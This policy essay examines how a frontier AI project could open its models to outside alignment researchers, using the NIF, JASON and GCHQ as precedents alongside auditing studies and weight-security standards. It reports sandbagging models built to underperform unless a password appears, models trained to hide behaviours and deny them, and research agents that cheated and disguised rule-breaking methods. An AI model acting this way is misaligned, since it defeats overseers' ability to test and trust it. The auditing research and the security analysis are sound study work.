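The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a 192-beam laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for those weapons, built NIF to help keep them reliable, according to the laboratory's *Call For Facility Time Proposals*. The beams heat and compress a tiny target so that physicists can study how matter behaves under extreme conditions. Astrophysicists are also interested in this because similar conditions exist inside planets and stars.

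The laboratory divides the laser's time among four programmes, according to its *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling*. Three are for fusion, nuclear weapons and other national security work. The fourth, Discovery Science, is for basic research, and academics usually get access to the laser through it.

An academic who wants to use NIF starts with a letter of intent. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's 2020 call for proposals limited the letter to three pages and said that the User Office and the head of Discovery Science would comment on it. She then writes a full proposal, which must explain why the experiment is uniquely suited to NIF. The laboratory's *2024 NIF Full Proposal Instructions* (2024) also require a plan for each laser shot and a backup plan in case the results differ significantly from her predictions. A panel of facility staff and outside experts judges the proposal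 on scientific merit. According to the laboratory's *Key Individuals, Committees, and Programs*, weapons proposals go to other panels, which assess how likely the team is to achieve its objectives. NIF's director uses the panels' advice to plan the year, and a committee with a member from each programme approves the schedule.

So far this is much like CERN, and NIF's users even elect a board to represent them. But they are using a machine that the government built for something else. According to the 2020 call for applications, a significant cut to the laboratory's fusion budget might reduce the time for Discovery Science. The academic share can also be small. At the Z machine, in another American weapons laboratory, basic science gets about 10 per cent of the shots, or around 14 a year, according to the *User Facilities Summary*. Academics compete for those shots with industry and the national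 laboratories.

Getting into Livermore is easier than one might expect. According to the laboratory's *Livermore Site Access*, visitors arrange their visit in advance and show identity documents to get a badge, and those who are not US citizens or permanent residents bring a passport and visa. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, also screens foreign visitors to its sites by nationality. At Berkeley Lab, another department laboratory, visitors from a list of "sensitive countries" need the department's approval, which takes 60 days, according to Berkeley Lab's *Visitors & Vendors*. Visitors from other countries only need to submit a request. Berkeley does no weapons work, so Livermore's rules are unlikely to be looser. Visitors to CERN need to give only a week's notice.

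Once inside, a user faces many small restrictions. She needs an escort until she has finished her training, and she needs more training before she can enter the control room. She can bring a phone but can't use its camera without a permit. Visitors and foreign nationals each have a separate computer network, according to the laboratory's *Computer Access*. NIF's programme leaders decide who can see archived data, according to the laboratory's *User Tools*, and some data-handling tools are for staff only. A liaison scientist deals with the facility for her on anything involving her data.

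NIF can also run secret experiments. Staff convert the facility and move control of the measuring instruments to a classified network. The laboratory's *Classified Operations* describes this as routine for several of the systems. A few instruments can't take classified data at all. The cameras that line up the targets can't take classified pictures, so a target's appearance must not reveal anything classified, even in a secret experiment. This probably makes it easier to return the laser to astrophysicists afterwards.

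Academic users work close to secrets they never see. They can presumably publish their results much as they would elsewhere, since the whole programme is for basic science. But they can only write about data the laboratory's staff have given them.

### JASON's summers

JASON, by contrast, shows its outsiders a great deal. About 20 physicists founded it in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters. In 2011 it had between 30 and 40 members, mostly eminent academics and all with top-secret clearances, according to the science writer Ann Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011). The US government normally gives such clearances only to citizens. By May 2026 JASON had about 70 members, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a government notice.

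The members meet in La Jolla for six weeks every summer and answer technical questions from government agencies. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, or about $25,500 for working five days a week for the whole session. They could have made ten times as much by consulting for industry, and six weeks is a large part of an academic's summer. Some come for only four days a week or skip a year, and the group worries about attendance.

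The building JASON's members use has rooms for different levels of secrecy. The US government's *JASON facilities requirements* (2021) include office space for about 40 members, at least two classified briefing rooms with 40 seats each, and a separate suite for the most sensitive intelligence, with ten computers for writing reports. A separate area for documents about nuclear weapons has room for four members to work. JASON uses the building intensively only from May to August, but someone has to keep it secure all year because the papers stay there.

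Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified when Finkbeiner wrote. Unclassified studies may also be classified later. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* lists a 2018 study of satellite performance for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. The study was originally unclassified, though for official use only, but the government classified it after someone requested it under freedom of information law.

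JASON has been unusually good at staying independent of the people who pay it. In the early 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told JASON to admit three people. JASON refused because it chooses its own members and thought these three did not meet its standards. DARPA, which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, then broke off the relationship. The group survived because a more senior office at the Pentagon found it new money.

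The Pentagon dropped JASON again in 2019. WAMC reported that the group was going to run out of money at the end of April until the National Nuclear Security Administration moved to take over the contract. Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep using JASON, but the Pentagon requested no money for it, so the House of Representatives added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. In March 2026 the Pentagon placed a one-year order worth up to $7.0 million for support for the group, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078*.

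A member who offends a sponsor still has a professorship, and the sponsor can't replace her with someone more agreeable. This seems to make JASON blunt. One official told Finkbeiner that giving the group an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. The Pentagon stopped developing a tank-mounted rail gun, which fires projectiles by electric current, on JASON's advice. In 1995 JASON concluded that the government could judge nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, which cleared the way for President Clinton to sign the treaty banning such tests.

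Those are among the few results that anyone can check. JASON doesn't formally track what becomes of its studies, and sponsors prefer to praise it in general terms. For her book about the group, Finkbeiner depended on its members' willingness to talk. According to *The Jasons*, a review in Physics Today, the book tells some episodes only in part, out of deference to the people she interviewed.

Still, JASON's members make a good argument that a secret programme needs people like them, because secret research can't go out for peer review and the small groups of government scientists who do it can lose touch with reality. The same could happen to an international frontier project if nobody outside it ever saw its safety research. A JASON for AI could read the project's internal results each summer and tell the member governments which of its safety claims don't hold up. It could not tell the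 public, and if the governments ignored it, nobody else would know. It also wouldn't do much alignment research, because its members would spend only a few weeks a year reading and arguing, and the research takes months of experiments on the models.

### Dividing open work from secret work

Scientists seem able to do secret work while employed elsewhere, as long as someone keeps the open and secret parts of the work apart. The Heilbronn Institute and JASON do this mainly by using separate rooms. NIF separates the work by time, switching the laser between open and classified operation, and by dataset, controlling which networks and archives each person can use.

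A split by room would suit an AI project fairly well. The Heilbronn Institute put its secure rooms near the universities, so its fellows don't have to divide their time between a department and a distant laboratory, as CERN's visitors did in the 1970s. A frontier project could set up similar rooms in many cities, with terminals connected to models that stay on its own computers. The project would have to guard each new room, though, and how well would depend on which attackers it was trying to keep out.

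A split by time is less useful. It works at NIF because the secrets are in certain experiments and their data, not the laser itself, and staff can clear them away before the academics arrive. An AI project could similarly remove its newest model at the weekend and load an older one for outside researchers. They would get a lot of computing power, but they could never study the newest model, because its weights would still be secret at the weekend.

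If access were split by dataset, the project could release records of what happened inside the model during particular tests without releasing the weights. But somebody has to choose the records. At NIF the heads of the programmes control access to the archive, which seems reasonable for data about compressed hydrogen. In an AI project, the people in that role might have trained the model. They might leave out a strange result because they honestly thought it was a mistake in the test, but strange results are what alignment researchers most need to see.

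NIF also avoids the hardest problem, because it doesn't have to trust its academic users with anything secret. GCHQ and JASON's sponsors show secrets to outsiders, but only after vetting them thoroughly. An AI project could combine these approaches, as some proposed designs do, and require more vetting the closer a researcher gets to the weights. The researchers who got closest would then work under conditions much more like a Heilbronn fellow's than a CERN user's.

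### Small groups of citizens

These arrangements are much smaller than CERN. If 50 Heilbronn fellows give half their time to GCHQ, they do as much secret work as 25 full-time researchers. If all 70 members of JASON came to La Jolla for six weeks a year, they would add the equivalent of about eight more. The total would be about 33, while CERN's ATLAS experiment alone has thousands of members.

A small group can rely partly on its members knowing one another. In 2011 JASON's incoming head had been a member for 14 years, which was less than the median. A longtime colleague would probably notice if someone started asking for papers unrelated to their study. CERN can't rely on this because too many people come and go. The Heilbronn Institute wants fellows who have finished or nearly finished a doctorate, and JASON mostly picks people who are already eminent. A project that copied either of them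 would have to do without the PhD students who do much of the work on CERN's experiments.

It is also hard to say how well these institutions have kept their secrets. GCHQ and the Pentagon have long paid for outsiders, which suggests they thought the risk was worth taking. But an agency that discovered a leak might well keep quiet, so the lack of a public scandal is only weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

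The biggest gap in these precedents is nationality. GCHQ takes only British nationals, and JASON's clearances are normally for Americans. NIF admits foreigners but keeps its secrets from them. In each case a single government decides whom to trust. It can investigate most of these people through its own police and tax records, and prosecute them in its own courts if they betray it. An international frontier project would have several governments, each knowing much more about its own citizens than about everyone else's. Britain would have to accept France's word that a French researcher was safe, or investigate her itself with far less information. If every member state could veto any researcher, the project might end up with very few.

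## How much model access alignment research needs

GCHQ has to clear its outside mathematicians because the problems it gives them are secret. An AI project could admit many more people, with much less vetting, if most alignment research required no access to secrets. That depends on how much of a model researchers need to see and change to do useful work.

### A ladder of access

The kinds of access form a rough ladder. Further down this table, researchers can do more and the project has more to lose:

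| Access | What the researcher can do | Alignment work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and read replies | Tests for false answers, dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour |
| Probabilities, reasoning text and fine-tuning through an interface | See how likely the model was to choose each word, read its working, and train it further on chosen examples | More precise measurements, checks for suspicious reasoning, searches for hidden abilities, trials of training that might fix a fault |
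| Internal activations | Read or change the numbers the model computes on the way to a reply | Interpretability, which tries to explain why a model behaves as it does |
| A copy of the weights | Run any program on the model | The same work without the project's permission, and new methods that its interface doesn't support |
| Training data, checkpoints and live training runs | Examine what the model learned from, compare saved earlier versions, and change the training itself | Tracing a fault to its cause, finding out when it appeared, preventing it in the next model |

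*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that works well for every level of model access. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. If she sees only outputs, she can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, ask the same questions, and compare the answers. She may catch it pandering, but if she doesn't, she may have asked the wrong questions.

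The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers would show a researcher how close it came to pandering when it gave a straight answer. If the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, she can check whether that reasoning mentions the user's politics. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples she supplies, would let her try to remove the pandering and see whether it returns.

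With access to the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), she could train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from them. If no probe can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to match. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than many answers that show no pandering. A badly made probe would also fail, so she would want to test it first on a model known to pander.

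None of this would explain why the model panders. She would need the training data and checkpoints to find that out. The model may pander because the people who rated its answers during training gave higher marks to the ones they agreed with.

The order of the ladder is a simplification, since a project could show someone its training data without giving her access to the activations. Experts also classify the kinds of access in different ways. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning alongside source code and training data.

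### Does anyone need a copy?

Security officers would worry most about researchers who hold a copy of the weights, but few kinds of research seem to require one. Casper and colleagues compare the techniques available at each level of access. A researcher who can run any process on a model, but can't copy the weights off the developer's computers, can use every technique on their list that someone with full white-box access can.

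Researchers can sometimes experiment on a model's internals without seeing the exact values inside. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that a researcher can train a probe on activations, or switch off part of a model to see what changes, without knowing the numbers involved.

An interface this flexible is hard to make safe. Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of weights and activations could let a researcher reconstruct the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. The project would need someone to check unusual requests and someone else to settle disputes over refusals.

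One way to save time is to give researchers a mock model that they can take apart freely. They develop an experiment on the mock, then send the experiment to the project, which runs it on the real model. Any model with public weights could serve as a mock if its design were similar enough.

### What researchers say they need

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and early 2023 and recorded how the researchers accessed the models they studied. Of these, 44 were about alignment or interpretability. In 25 of them, the researchers' own organisation had built the model. Another 17 used models with public weights, and two mixed several kinds of access. None relied only on a commercial interface. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. The 15 papers about how to test models needed less access, and five of them used only a commercial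 interface.

The counts measure what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and then added papers that cited those publications. Researchers at AI companies had their own models available and naturally used them. The interfaces on sale in 2023 were also quite limited, so researchers who had no other access may have chosen other topics.

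In interviews with 12 researchers, seven academics said that access to models often decided whether a project went ahead. Seven of the 12 also said that some abilities appeared only in the largest models, and that they couldn't study these abilities properly on the public models of the time.

Eight researchers complained that they knew too little about the models they were using. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher whose explanation of a model's odd behaviour assumed that its developer had trained it with human ratings. After publishing, the researcher learned that the developer hadn't, so the explanation no longer held. A frontier project could prevent such mistakes by telling outsiders how it trained each model, but its training methods might be among its most valuable secrets.

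A less demanding request was to keep old model versions available, so that researchers can finish an experiment after a new model comes out and other people can repeat it. The project would only have to set aside some computing power.

By 2026 some outsiders wanted to use frontier models as research assistants as well as study them. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from that June, argues that AI will soon speed up research so much that giving outside safety researchers the same models as company employees might help more than having ten times as many outside researchers. Using a model this way requires only its outputs, but it has to be the newest model. One commenter replied that studying models is just as important and requires other kinds of access, such as the ability to fine-tune them and inspect their internals. An AI project might attract outsiders by letting them use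 its newest model as an assistant, much as CERN attracts physicists with its beams, even if it restricted fine-tuning and access to internals.

Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to risk when outsiders test models for dangerous abilities. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model that is a large advance on its predecessors might require white-box access and full information about how its developer built it. This makes sense for safety, but it would give outsiders the deepest access to the models that a project most wanted to guard.

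### Auditing games

What researchers can do with different levels of access is better evidence of how much they need than their requests are. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to hide something and another group tries to find out what. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, in which four teams with different access looked for a hidden objective in one model. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the effect of access is hard to separate from the effect of skill.

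The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game with a single team of auditors and gave them more access as it went on. The auditors looked for sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. A model that sandbags on tests of dangerous abilities might look safe enough to release.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, a model with public weights. They trained two of these to sandbag, which meant doing badly unless a password appeared in the question. The other three were honest. A blue team of about the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging.

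In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts of the tests, question the models and use probes on their activations, but it couldn't train the models. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. This helped it find the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

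The black-box methods failed because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model and because the red team had given the honest models odd habits, such as double negatives, that made them look suspicious. Probes did better, pointing to deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But the odd habits also set off false alarms, and the blue team couldn't tell which alarms to trust. Black-box methods had mostly worked in an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort.

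Training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred. It also requires a correct answer, which nobody may have for an open-ended task.

I find this fairly encouraging for a project that wants to keep its weights in-house. A researcher could supply the example through an interface, and the project could train the model and rerun the test without showing her the weights. But the AI Security Institute's summary of the results, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, notes that outside testers don't always have access to training.

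One game with one blue team can't give reliable success rates. The red team also directly trained the models to sandbag. A model that worked out on its own when to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might resist the training that exposed these models.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues worked around the shortage of human teams by having an AI do the auditing. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them all not to confess. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small Anthropic model. It questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits on each version with each set of tools.

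With nothing but an ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools were all black-box:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the model continue a piece of plain text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

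The tools worked this well only when a second AI generated a wide range of prompts for them. Without the second AI, the agent did no better with the tools than with chat.

One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. With user sampling, where the model writes the user's message, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent claimed to work at various AI companies and compared the replies.

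White-box tools helped most with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average, because it followed false leads from their noisy results. One tool, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models began admitting to faults they didn't have.

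Still, white-box tools sometimes made a large difference. One of the easily audited models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up, and the agent spotted this in one of 16 chat runs. A tool that picks out the concepts active inside the model raised that to eight, and one that describes the activations in plain language raised it to 14. But two of the black-box tools reached 15.

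A stronger auditor might get more out of white-box tools. In one case, a tool detected the format of programming competitions in a model's internal processing, a topic closely related to the model's tendency to fake solutions to coding tests. The auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never worked out what the model was doing, though a human specialist with a few weeks might have.

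Even the black-box tools need more than a chatbot account, because an ordinary chat doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply or skip the chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues also needed full access to Llama's weights to build the models with known secrets that they tested the tools on. Researchers may therefore need deep access to at least one model to learn how to audit others from outside.

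### Are black-box audits insufficient?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need white-box access and information about how a developer built the model. Nobody can try every possible input, they wrote, so black-box tests can find faults but can't rule them out. Developers who know the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. White-box methods can also find failures that no human would think to look for, and can help developers fix a fault at its source. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would benefit from better access.

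*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Such access gives evidence of how the system behaves, regardless of its internals, and is less risky for the developer. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access.

The experiments most strongly support Casper and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning can expose abilities a model isn't showing. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning on one example exposed such abilities after 160 hours of other methods had mostly failed. The game also supports their warning that a model can pass black-box tests because someone trained it to.

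Their case for interpretability looks weaker. Probes were promising but unreliable in the sandbagging game, and in *AuditBench* the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by a little extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally. If so, white-box tools might do even worse on a real frontier model.

Neither black-box access nor today's white-box tools can rule out a hidden fault, so a project would miss things even if it gave outsiders full access. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Access to outputs, prefilling and fine-tuning seems to offer the most benefit for the least risk. The project could also give activations to researchers who can explain what they would do with them. The best mix of access could change quickly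 if interpretability improves, so the project would benefit from an interface it can extend.

### How far open-weight models can stand in

Anyone can download an open-weight model and do what they like with it, which gives them every level of access up to a copy of the weights. If such models were good enough for alignment research, outside researchers might hardly need the project.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first public closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four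 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

These figures compare only public models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The forum post on access predicted that public models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Adding that lag to Raschka's three months would put open-weight models six to nine months behind the internal models, which an international project would most want to check.

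The gap between open-weight and frontier models is also this small only because companies release their weights. If states gave a single project a monopoly on frontier development, they would presumably stop companies from training and releasing models nearly as good. Open-weight models would then keep falling further behind while outside researchers came to depend on them.

For many alignment problems, a much weaker model is enough. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten common faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The experiments used open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. For each fault, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training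 methods, testing them and sharing their results. Each trial took about half an hour on one processor.

The researchers scored a method on each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. For each fault, the researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each test using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method therefore scored zero overall if it left even one test unimproved. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

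The agents reduced all ten faults. Their methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas while the agents were judged on the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

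### When AI does the research

If agents can do this much, a project might need fewer outside researchers to run experiments. It would still need people to decide which faults to look for and how to measure them, but an outside researcher can design a test without seeing the weights. The project could then have agents run her test on the real model, on its own computers, and send her the results.

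The agents need supervision, though. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents reran the same method to try for a lucky score. A few tried to disguise methods that broke the rules.

Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research is too fuzzy to check against a test. Agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer might then be confident that a dangerous model was safe. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests could already measure, and accept that their results may not carry over to work that is harder to judge.

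Outsiders who don't share the project's assumptions would be useful for catching such errors, but to do it properly they would need to see the agents' code, data and failed experiments. Those records might reveal a lot about how the project trains its models, so checking automated research could require more access than doing research by hand on an open-weight model.

### Questions that need the project's own models

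An open-weight model can have the same test scores as a closed one but quite different faults. A researcher may develop her method on an open-weight model such as Kimi, but to find out whether the project's newest model is hiding something, she has to examine that model.

An alignment researcher would need the newest model to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. In 2023 researchers gave arithmetic and keeping track of variables as examples. A later model might be the first that can reliably detect when someone is testing it, and a fix that works on a weaker model might only teach the later one to behave well during tests.

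Open weights are less useful for questions about training. In August 2026 Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its training data. A few groups do release weights, data and code together. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin. With these models, outsiders can trace a behaviour back to the text that caused it, but they can't use OLMo's data to learn what went wrong in the project's own data.

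Chen and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested whether their approach would work on a frontier model. They used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for about 60 hours creating training data for the checkpoint and tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This was probably their most important experiment for the future of alignment, because developers may soon rely on existing models to align stronger ones. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could have run the experiment without its help.

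Live training runs are even harder to share. A researcher who notices a model becoming deceptive halfway through training may want to change the data or the rewards and see what happens. The project would have to trust her with its training methods and with a run that might be very expensive.

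## What protecting a frontier model demands of the people near it

A researcher who could change a live training run would be working near the model's weights, the most valuable file the project owned. Unlike CERN's collision data, the weights are worth stealing, and a single copy would give a thief most of their value.

A model's weights combine everything expensive about training it: the computing, the data and the improvements in method, according to a 2024 report on securing weights by RAND, an American research organisation. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. He still needs the layout of the network, which he may be able to infer from the file, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running models of the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments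 of words).

By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. A company can't disable a stolen model the way it can a stolen password. It can only build a better model, which makes the stolen copy less valuable over time but no less dangerous.

A model's weights are easier to guard than most of what an AI company owns, because the file is large and most users can work through an interface that doesn't give them a copy.

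### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one below. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND's later study of secret methods:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
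| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

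RAND makes more cautious claims about the higher security levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the attacks listed for that level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of those listed for SL5.

Insiders are in the same row as criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. That row covers a disgruntled researcher acting alone, but a researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service has that service's money and expertise, so stopping her would take SL4 or SL5. An international project would have to plan for recruited researchers, and some of the states capable of recruiting them might be its own members.

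AI companies have promised to protect their weights but say little about how well they do it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists weight security as a common element. Anthropic's standard for its more capable models, ASL-3, specifies which attackers it is and isn't meant to stop, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk.

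Outside estimates put frontier companies around the middle of RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and noted that none of this was public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined state.

### What the highest level would be like to work in

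The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the top security level, by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it. According to MATS, a research training programme, the Task Force is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies.

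The draft describes a computer network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and every machine that trains the model, runs it or examines its internals. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

That last rule would be hard on interpretability researchers, who often try something, look at the result and try something else. Each new idea might have to wait for approval. The rule would suit fine-tuning better, since one approved program can train the model on many different examples. The examples would still have to be checked for malicious content, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

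The draft also calls for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take far too long even if nobody noticed. Each organisation would set its own limit. At one megabit a second, for example, copying out a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take about 185 days.

The same limit would also hinder honest research. If one layer of the model computes 10,000 numbers for each token, also at two bytes each, the connection could carry that layer's activations for at most about six tokens a second. A researcher would have to analyse the activations inside the enclave and take out only a summary.

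For staff, the draft sets five sensitivity levels. The main obligations build up like this:

| Sensitivity level | What the person accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard confidentiality agreement, monitoring and periodic criminal-record checks |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts and limits on secondary employment |
| 4 | Interviews with her and her referees, giving notice of travel, and two-person approval for critical operations |
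| 5 | Intensive monitoring, special rules for people in charge of weights, and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The organisation rescreens them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

The limits on secondary employment are central to whether the CERN model could work, because a user always has another employer. Thiergart and colleagues don't ban second jobs, so a project could approve a researcher's university post when it admitted her. Reporting foreign contacts would be more awkward, because most of her colleagues in an international project might be foreigners.

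A visiting researcher at level 4 would also have trouble getting to a terminal. Every access point to the network must be in a shielded room that only people at level 5 may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. She would need someone from level 5 beside her all day, recording what she did. The rooms can be in other cities, like the secure rooms that GCHQ's mathematicians use near their universities, but each would need its own highly vetted escorts.

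Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. They also leave open how to screen people who aren't US citizens. An American company could postpone that question by hiring mostly Americans, but an international project would face it from the start.

Better hardware could reduce the need for vetting. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other fields what mattered most. Protecting weights in hardware while a model runs ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant module to hold them ranked eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, which may gain from such recommendations. If the hardware worked, even a dishonest researcher would have little chance to copy the weights, so the project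 would not need to know as much about her. However, Thiergart and colleagues find that today's commercial chips do not meet SL5's requirements.

Few models would need all this. The draft is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and it allows less risky models to run outside the enclaves. A project could put its newest model under SL5 and give most outside researchers an older one under looser rules.

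### How risk grows with numbers

Suppose each person with access has the same chance, *p*, of causing a serious breach in a given year, through malice or carelessness, and that one person's breach makes nobody else's more or less likely. The chance that all *n* people get through the year without a breach is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

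1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *p* for an AI project, so the table includes three values. Fifty people is about the size of GCHQ's group of mathematicians, and 12,000 is close to CERN's number of users.

| People with access | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 12,000 | 11.3% | 69.9% | Over 99.9% |

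If 12,000 people could copy a project's weights, the project would probably lose them within a year or two, even if only one person in 10,000 caused a breach each year. The risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 50 people over ten years carry the same risk as 500 people over one year.

If closer monitoring cut each person's risk by a factor of ten, the project could admit ten times as many people at about the same total risk. In the table, 500 people with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each are together no riskier than 50 people with a risk of 1 in 1,000 each.

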